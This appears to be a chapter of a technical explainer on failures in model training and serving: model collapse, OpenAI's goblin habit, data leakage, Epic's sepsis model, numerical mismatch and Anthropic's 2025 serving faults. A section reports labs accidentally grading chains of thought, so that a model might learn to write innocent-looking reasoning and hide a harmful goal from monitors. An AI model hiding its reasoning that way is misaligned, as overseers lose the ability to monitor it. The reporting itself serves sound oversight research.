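Researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. Loss on test stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's outputs replaced the earlier training data, but stayed the same or fell when the outputs were added to it. Adding outputs also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried equally large sets made entirely of new model outputs. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

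For linear regression, the paper gives an exact comparison. Here n is the generation, and the error of the first model is 1:

error with replacement = n

error with accumulation = 1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²

| Generation | Error with replacement | Error with accumulation | Original share of accumulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 1% |

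The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data that generation i adds make up only 1/i of its training set, so the new noise is divided by i and its contribution to the squared error is divided by i².

Accumulation worked less well for images. In models that generated faces, the error still grew, though slowly, and variety declined. The faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. The children's stories used as "real" data are also an odd baseline, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

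Ordinary web crawls provide some of this protection because they keep collecting old pages. These pages make models out of date, as the previous section described, but they also keep older human writing in the training set.

### The dispute over what "collapse" means

The two studies are partly about different things. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern the average error, which may rise a little, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Four concern the outputs, which may lose variety, lose rare cases, blend separate categories or contain things that never appeared in real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model improves with more data.

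Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser's team disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure as long as real data accumulate, but they do expect models to lose rare cases, at an unknown rate. They calculate that total collapse in a simple model would take trillions of generations at the scale of the public web. This is reassuring only about total collapse, because rare cases disappear much sooner. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the paper is not an independent assessment.

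The disagreement continued in 2026. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and says that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The proof is compatible with the accumulation result. If a fixed share of the data contains the same errors, more data won't remove them, so the model's error can stop falling without growing indefinitely.

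*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studied networks of models that learn from one another and found that the source of the synthetic data matters more than its presence. In its theory, a model can train entirely on another model's outputs without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources. A model collapses if errors can reach it from a model that has no stable source.

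These results are hard to apply to a web crawl, because nobody has labelled which pages a model wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies describe how collapse develops but offer no way to judge an unlabelled collection. It adds that language models can stay fluent while getting more facts wrong, so checking fluency would not be enough.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

A habit can also spread through data that a company generates and selects itself. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened with ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to check for them too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI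 wasn't especially alarmed, and it doesn't give the original rate, so the words may still have been rare.

The habit became stronger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt included instructions to use playful language and appreciate the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

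The prompt explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had also used a reward signal to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare outputs for the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets, while a reward unaffected by the words would have done so in about half.

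This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as training went on, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI's explanation is a loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it generates during training.
3. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
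4. Fine-tuning on them makes the model still more likely to mention goblins, even in ordinary conversations.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

There is good evidence that the reward encouraged goblins in Nerdy answers. The evidence for the rest of the loop is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without the reward or without the reused answers. The habit could have spread through the shared parameters during reinforcement learning, with the fine-tuning data adding little. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures.

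OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. People noticed this line after GPT-5.5's release in April, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, and OpenAI published its explanation that month. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that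 deletes the line, for users who want the goblin references back.

### What a less visible habit would have looked like

Mentions of goblins were easy to investigate because a computer can search for the word. Bogdanovici suggests in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that the same training could have spread habits that are harder to search for, such as a preference for certain forms of argument or a reluctance to contradict people.

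Suppose the Nerdy reward had slightly favoured answers that sounded certain, and the share of overconfident answers had risen from 4% to 6%. No single answer would have looked strange. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) says that identifying even a verbal tic takes repeated observations in comparable contexts, and that a useful baseline is language with a similar purpose and audience. OpenAI would have needed about 1,900 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. Somebody would also have had to judge whether each answer was more confident than the facts justified. A model judge trained on the same reused answers might have had the same bias.

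The concentration of goblin mentions in one personality was an important clue, but OpenAI could see it only because it could count those mentions. A reward that applied to every response would not have left this clue. User reactions might not have helped either, since people may like confident answers, just as they sometimes preferred agreeable ones in the GPT-4o case.

Removing the habit would have been harder too. A filter can delete every example that contains "goblin" and lose little of value. A filter for confident answers would also delete correct ones, and filtering out only the unjustified ones would require the right answer to every question. Even then, the remaining examples might pass on the habit, since the number-sequence experiment in an earlier section showed that filtering out visible signs of a trait doesn't always stop its transfer.

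## Mistakes in data pipelines and training runs

The reward behind ChatGPT's goblins ran as OpenAI had written it but had an effect nobody had foreseen. Engineers also make simpler mistakes, such as loading the wrong file, filling in a missing value with the wrong number or letting test answers into the training data. Many of these happen in the data pipeline, the code that turns raw records into the numbers a model uses.

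Mistakes in data pipelines and training runs rarely cause a crash. An ordinary program often stops when something is wrong, such as a missing file. A model multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results, and this arithmetic still works when the numbers are wrong.

### A missing blood test becomes a zero

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn nurses about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model uses the patient's heart rate and the level of lactate in the blood, which is about 1 millimole per litre in healthy people and rises in severe illness:

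log-odds of sepsis = −5 + 0.9 × lactate + 0.04 × (heart rate − 80)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the software converts them to a probability. It alerts a nurse when the risk is above 10%.

| Patient | Lactate value the model gets | Heart rate | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 80 | 1.6% |
| Very ill | 4 | 120 | 55% |
| Very ill, lactate result missing | 0 | 120 | 3.2% |
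| Healthy, lactate in a different unit | 9 | 80 | 96% |

One night, the connection to the laboratory fails. Years ago, a programmer added a rule that replaces missing values with zero so that the software would keep running. No living person has a lactate level of zero, but the formula scores it as an excellent result. The very ill patient's calculated risk drops from 55% to 3.2%, and no nurse gets an alert.

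When missing values are recorded as zeros, the mistake is hard to see in summary statistics. If 2% of a hospital's patients have a missing lactate result, the zeros might lower the average only from 1.5 to 1.47.

The last row shows what would happen if the laboratory switched to milligrams per decilitre, which makes the numbers about nine times as large. Nearly every patient would trigger an alert, and the staff would probably notice within hours. The less obvious mistake could do more harm because it could last for months.

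Filling gaps with zeros in the training data too doesn't solve the problem. Doctors seldom order a lactate test for patients who seem well, so a model could learn to associate a zero with low risk. That association would not hold when a zero came from a broken connection instead of a doctor's decision not to order the test.

### How answers leak into the data

A stray zero makes a model worse. Leakage makes it look better than it is, so developers have less reason to investigate. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, divide leakage into eight types. Four kinds of mistake cover most of them:

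- **Preprocessing on all the data.** Suppose researchers measure 10,000 genes in 100 patients, and none of the genes has anything to do with the disease. By chance, about ten will still pass a 1-in-1,000 significance test. If the researchers choose those ten using every patient and only then set some patients aside for testing, the genes will seem to predict the disease in the test patients too, because those patients helped to select them.
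- **Duplicates across the split.** Some teams copy rare cases to balance their data. If a team makes ten copies of each sick patient's record and then puts a random fifth of all the records in the test set, almost every sick patient in the test will also be in the training data. The chance that a test record has no copy there is 0.2^9, or about one in two million. Different images of the same patient cause a similar problem, as in a study that tried to predict gene mutations from tissue samples.
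- **Features recorded after the outcome.** One study predicted high blood pressure using, among other things, whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor who wants to know whether a new patient will develop the condition doesn't have that information.
- **Future data in training.** A model trained on records from 2021 and tested on records from 2019 can use knowledge that nobody had in 2019.

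Duplicates are a particular problem for language models because benchmark questions and their answers appear on web pages that developers collect for training. GPT-5.2 probably learned the unstated SWE-bench Verified requirements described earlier through this kind of leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan also count any test on the wrong population as leakage, such as an autism study that left out borderline cases. Their definition is broader than the usual one, since no answer has slipped into the data, but such a test also makes the measured accuracy too high.

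### How many studies have leakage

The two researchers keep a list of reviews that found leakage in scientific papers. The latest version, dated May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. Almost a quarter of these papers come from one review of legal research, which found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

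The total doesn't show how common leakage is. In the 20 reviews that state how many papers they examined, the affected share ranged from 15% to 100%. Researchers may be more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem, which would make these shares too high. But most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they would have missed many mistakes.

The count of affected papers also depends on judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan's early table, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), listed all 62 papers in a review of radiology as affected, but the current table lists 16.

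Leakage can go undetected for years in prominent work. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited more than 600 times before anyone found the error.

### The models that seemed to predict civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan then tested how far leakage had changed the conclusions of one field. Political scientists traditionally studied civil war with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but several recent papers claimed that more complex models predicted wars far better.

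Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers. Twelve of these predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the twelve, the only four that claimed complex models were better. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected mistakes in four papers. One paper had filled in missing values, such as a country's economic figures, using the training and test data together. Two misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and one used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After the corrections, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

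Leakage raised the scores of the simple models too, but complex models gained more from it because they can fit more intricate patterns.

The result is convincing for these four papers, because the correction removed the effect they had claimed. It doesn't show that complex models are useless for predicting wars, since they might learn real patterns from better data. Wars are also so rare that even a correct test can measure a model's performance only roughly. Another of the twelve papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, and its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

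According to the 2022 version, nobody could have found the four papers' errors just by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a 21-question form in which researchers would argue that their model has no leakage. The form would have flagged all four papers if the researchers had answered correctly. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reviewers can't check the answers without the code and data, and that wrong answers could give false reassurance.

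### Epic's sepsis model

The same kind of mistake can affect patients. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, like the one in the earlier example, but with many more inputs.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

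In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The company added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A low threshold does raise the number of false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

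A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. The model's inputs included antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor has already started treatment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this explanation on 77,582 hospital stays, also at Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time removing more of the later scores:

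| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from predictions made after clinicians suspected sepsis.

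An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance, but it may slightly understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and a longer stay gives a patient without sepsis more chances to get a high score by accident. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, whereas patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. The early scores also draw on fewer measurements, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

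Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that studies in real clinical settings had linked the model to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and to patients getting antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes one study in which patients got antibiotics a little under an hour earlier. These findings don't contradict the Michigan results, because an alert that arrives after a doctor suspects sepsis could still speed up treatment, even though it doesn't add a diagnosis.

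### The revised model

Epic started work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the first Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version, released in 2022, used a different type of model and an international definition of sepsis, and each hospital could fine-tune it on its own records.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Excluding scores from after clinicians had recognised sepsis lowered the new version's AUC only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that Epic fixed most of the leakage.

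The new results probably still overstate the model's performance somewhat. On Epic's advice, the study left out patients who met the criteria within the first hour if no blood count was available. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. An alert could also make a patient more likely to count as a sepsis case by prompting a doctor to order the antibiotics and culture that the definition requires. This effect can't have been large, since the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the new version.

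Most of the alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

According to Epic's figures, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 still used the original.

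### When training code and live code disagree

A model trained on correct data can still make mistakes if live inputs differ from that data. This mismatch, called training–serving skew, often arises because different teams write the code that prepares the training data and the code that prepares live inputs.

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's temperature at 2:00 p.m. but enters it at 4:00, and the record shows the time of measurement. The training code treats this value as available at 2:30. The live code at 2:30 can't find it and uses the morning's temperature instead. Both programs work as their developers intended, but the model gets older information after deployment than it did in training. Testing on stored records won't reveal the problem, because the test uses the training code too.

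A more direct test is to save the inputs that the live code computes, run the training code on the same cases with the data as it stood at that moment, and compare the results. Any difference comes from a fault in one of the programs or in the timing of the data.

### Two probabilities for the same word

Reinforcement learning of language models has a form of skew that occurs inside the training run. Developers usually use a fast inference engine to generate the answers and a separate training engine to calculate how to change the parameters.

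Both programs load the same parameters, but they can give the same token different probabilities. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in numerical precision, in the order of additions and in the low-level code. The order matters because computers round the result of each addition. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, whereas adding the two 1s first gives 258.

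According to the same paper, the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny difference can change which subnetworks process the token, and this can change the output much more than rounding alone.

Most differences are small, but they can add up. If one engine gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the other does, their probabilities for a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in each batch, but for some tokens the difference reached 1.0, meaning that one engine gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

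A training run can collapse when the sampling engine and the training engine assign very different probabilities to just a few tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on the model of the same name, says that collapse often began with one or a few such tokens. The sampling engine might give one a probability above 40% while the training engine gave it 1%. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two probabilities typically differed by about 0.1 percentage points. Some remedies only delayed the collapse by a few steps, but strict filtering of the affected data prevented it.

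Another remedy is to weight each token by the ratio of the two probabilities:

weight = probability in the training engine / probability in the inference engine

The importance weighting described in the section on drift gives a token a weight of 0.025 if its probability is 1% in the trainer and 40% in the inference engine, so the token hardly affects training. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that this weighting corrects the choice of each token but not the choice of the text before it, which also came from the inference engine.

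Researchers disagree about how much rounding is to blame. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows as training goes on, and that repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level. The two explanations are compatible, since rounding could create the initial difference and large parameter updates could then amplify it. But they call for different fixes, and a run may still fail if the developer only improves the precision.

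### Mistakes that laboratories have disclosed

Outsiders seldom learn about mistakes in a training run unless the developer reports them, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that early versions of the model complied with dangerous instructions, such as requests for help planning terrorist attacks. Anthropic discusses this in its system card, the report it publishes with a model, under "excessive compliance with harmful system-prompt instructions".

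While investigating the problem, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Restoring the dataset largely solved the problem. The omission hadn't caused a crash, because training runs just as well on the remaining examples. Anthropic could have caught it earlier with a simple check that compared the datasets the run was supposed to use with the ones it loaded.

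Several other disclosures concern a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to look for signs of cheating or harmful plans. They usually try to keep it from affecting the model's reward, because if a grader penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing what it does.

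*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several such incidents. In the largest, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's chains of thought. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the earlier error.

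That criticism seems fair, because an error this large is easy to find by reading a sample of the inputs. If 8% of the inputs to a grader contain text that shouldn't be there, a random sample of 50 has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Finding the much smaller error would have required a larger sample or an automatic search.

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake by letting graders see the chain of thought in some of the training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well people can monitor the models' reasoning, but says it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

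Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* gives an example of what such analyses might miss. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of its reasoning, and training had taught it to stop mentioning the goal. Its other reasoning would be unchanged, so its score on a general monitorability test would stay the same. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer they thought this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

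Developers can also incorrectly record what a model trained on. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic had said it trained only on the benchmark's public training set, but it had mixed the public training and test puzzles and trained on a new split of the combined set. Anthropic also replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that it hadn't trained on. Without the correction, readers could have mistaken the public scores for results on unseen puzzles.

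These cases don't show that Anthropic and OpenAI make more mistakes than other developers, because a company that publishes nothing about its training runs will have no disclosed mistakes.

### Why data dependencies are hard to track

In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that dependencies on data lead to more technical debt (future work created by shortcuts in software) than dependencies on code. If a programmer deletes a function that other code needs, standard tools can list the places that use it, and the program may fail to build. Similar tools for data were much rarer, so a team could change a database column without knowing that another team's model used it.

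In one example, a company introduces new product numbers. To ease the change, it keeps both the old and new numbers as inputs to a model. New products get only new numbers, but the model continues to rely on the old numbers for older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions for those products get worse.

Sculley and colleagues also describe how changing one input can affect how a model uses all the others. In the sepsis formula, removing heart rate and retraining would change the weight on lactate, since the two tend to rise together. Engineers therefore can't repair one input and assume the rest of the model will stay the same.

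"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) recommends keeping a fixed, versioned copy of any input that another team controls, so that the model's owners decide when to accept a change. However, the copy becomes outdated. The paper also recommends regularly retraining the model without each input in turn and dropping the inputs that contribute little, so that fewer inputs can break the model.

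### Schemas, range tests and skew tests

The most basic protection is a schema, a list of the inputs a model expects and the rules each must satisfy. For the sepsis model, it might require lactate to be a number between 0.3 and 30, in millimoles per litre, and to be missing for no more than 5% of patients who had the test. Software checks new data against the schema and warns an engineer or stops running when the data break a rule.

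The range test would catch the zeros at once. But it would miss most of the damage from a changed unit, because the 9 recorded for a healthy patient is a possible value for a very ill one. After the change, only patients with a true level above about 3.3 would have recorded values over the limit.

A skew test compares the whole distribution of live values with the training data. The change of unit would raise the average lactate from 1.5 to 13.5, which even a crude test would detect. But it could easily miss the zeros, which lower the average by only 2%. The two tests therefore cover different mistakes, and both have to run before anyone replaces missing values, because replacing them removes the evidence.

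With millions of records, a standard significance test for skew between training and live data will flag differences too small to matter. In a 2019 paper on data validation, Breck and colleagues at Google instead measured the largest change in the share of any single value. If 40% of the training records came from one hospital ward and 46% of the live ones do, the change is 6 percentage points. Engineers can set a limit based on the size of change they care about.

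*The ML Test Score* (Breck et al., 2017) offers a way to rate how thoroughly a team tests its system. It lists 28 tests in four groups of seven, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for carrying out a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and regularly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with 7 points in three groups and 1 in the fourth scores 1.

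Using the lowest total discourages teams from perfecting their model tests while ignoring their data. But the score measures only whether a team runs a test, so a range test that allowed a lactate level of zero could still earn the full point.

Schemas and skew tests also wouldn't have caught the leakage in Epic's first model. The antibiotic orders were real, had valid values and could have been just as common in live use as in training. To find the leakage, somebody had to compare the time of each score with the time doctors began to act.

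## Mistakes in serving software, prompts and configuration

A mistake in the serving software, prompts or settings can make a well-trained model give bad answers, even though its parameters have not changed.

### How software picks the next token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it draws a token at random, so a token with a probability of 25% comes up about a quarter of the time.

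Drawing from the whole vocabulary is risky because it contains many bad tokens. If together they have just 1% of the probability at each step, an answer of 500 tokens will contain about five of them. Software therefore discards the unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens, from most to least probable, until their probabilities add up to at least p, then scales up those probabilities to total 100%.

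Suppose only four tokens have any real chance:

| Token | Model's probability | After top-p with p = 0.9 | After a fault drops token A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 63.2% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 26.3% | 62.5% |
| C | 10% | 10.5% | 25% |
| D | 5% | 0% | 12.5% |

With p = 0.9, the software keeps A, B and C, which add up to 95%. The last column uses p = 0.99, which would normally keep all four tokens, but a fault has removed A. The other three add up to 40%, so B's chance becomes 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%.

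Dropping the top token does the most harm when the model is nearly certain. If a line of code needs a closing bracket and the model gives the bracket a 99.5% probability, dropping it guarantees an error.

### Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025

A fault of this kind was one of three that affected Claude in late summer 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each of which needs its own software.

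The first fault began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for a longer context window that let the model take in up to a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

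About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a small error rate can affect that many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong kind of server, this would have happened at least once to a third of the people who sent 50 requests. The chances were not independent, however, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Some users therefore got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

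The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

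The third fault went back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero and added a workaround. This happened because different parts of the program used number formats of different precision. In a simplified example, one part sets a cut-off at the highest probability, 0.603, and discards every token below it. Another part stores the same probability in a shorter format, which rounds it to 0.6016, so the most probable token falls below the cut-off and is discarded.

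On 26 August 2025, Anthropic released new sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug affected approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. This method is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but the bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, including sets without the most probable token.

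This fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). It also came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so trying to debug it could make it disappear. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found reports consistent with it for Opus 3. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too. It then switched to exact top-k, which slowed the system less than it once had.

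### Why the checks missed them

Anthropic's checks failed to catch the faults before users did. The company ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the models by hand, and used canary releases, which give a new version to a small group first.

Part of the problem was that averages can hide failures in a small share of requests, as they can with rare groups in training data. If misrouted requests got a correct answer 60% of the time instead of 80%, Sonnet 4's overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points at 0.8% of traffic, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. Even at 16% of traffic, it would fall by only 3.2 points. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers actually were.

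According to the postmortem, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer could miss a wrong token along the way. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly those users hadn't submitted as feedback. Because the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

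Anthropic's first public explanation was also incomplete. On 9 September, its status page *Model output quality* (2025) described two faults as resolved. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second. Only the postmortem on 17 September mentioned the corrupted tokens.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Testing those systems matters most for a routing fault, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server would miss the fault.

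### Why identical requests can get different answers

A server's batch size can change a model's answer even when nothing is broken. Identical requests often produce different text at temperature zero, even though there is no random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random number generator's seed, a common remedy, makes random draws repeatable but doesn't solve this problem.

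The underlying cause is rounding, because a computer can get different totals from the same numbers if it adds them in a different order, as the previous section showed with 256 + 1 + 1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that many engineers were mostly wrong about why the order varies in language models. They attributed it to a chip's thousands of parallel calculations finishing at unpredictable times. When the lab's researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result was identical.

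What varies is the number of other requests in the batch:

1. When a server is busy, the batch is large, and each of the chip's cores can add up all the numbers in a sum from beginning to end.
2. When the server is quiet, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits a single sum between several cores and then adds their subtotals.
3. This changes the order of the additions, and the model's scores change in their last digits.
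4. If two tokens were almost tied, the small change can reverse their order. Everything the model writes afterwards then follows from a different word.

The researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless.

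Numerical precision can matter more for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. AIME has only 30 problems, so this equals fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was about one point. With 32-bit numbers, the variation nearly vanished on both sets.

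Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences to the order in which parallel threads run, the explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. But the Yuan team's measurements fit the lab's newer explanation just as well, because changing the chips or the batch size also changes how the software divides up the sums.

Batching rarely changes any single token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's predictions when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two best tokens had nearly equal scores. At that rate, if changes were independent, about 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one changed token.

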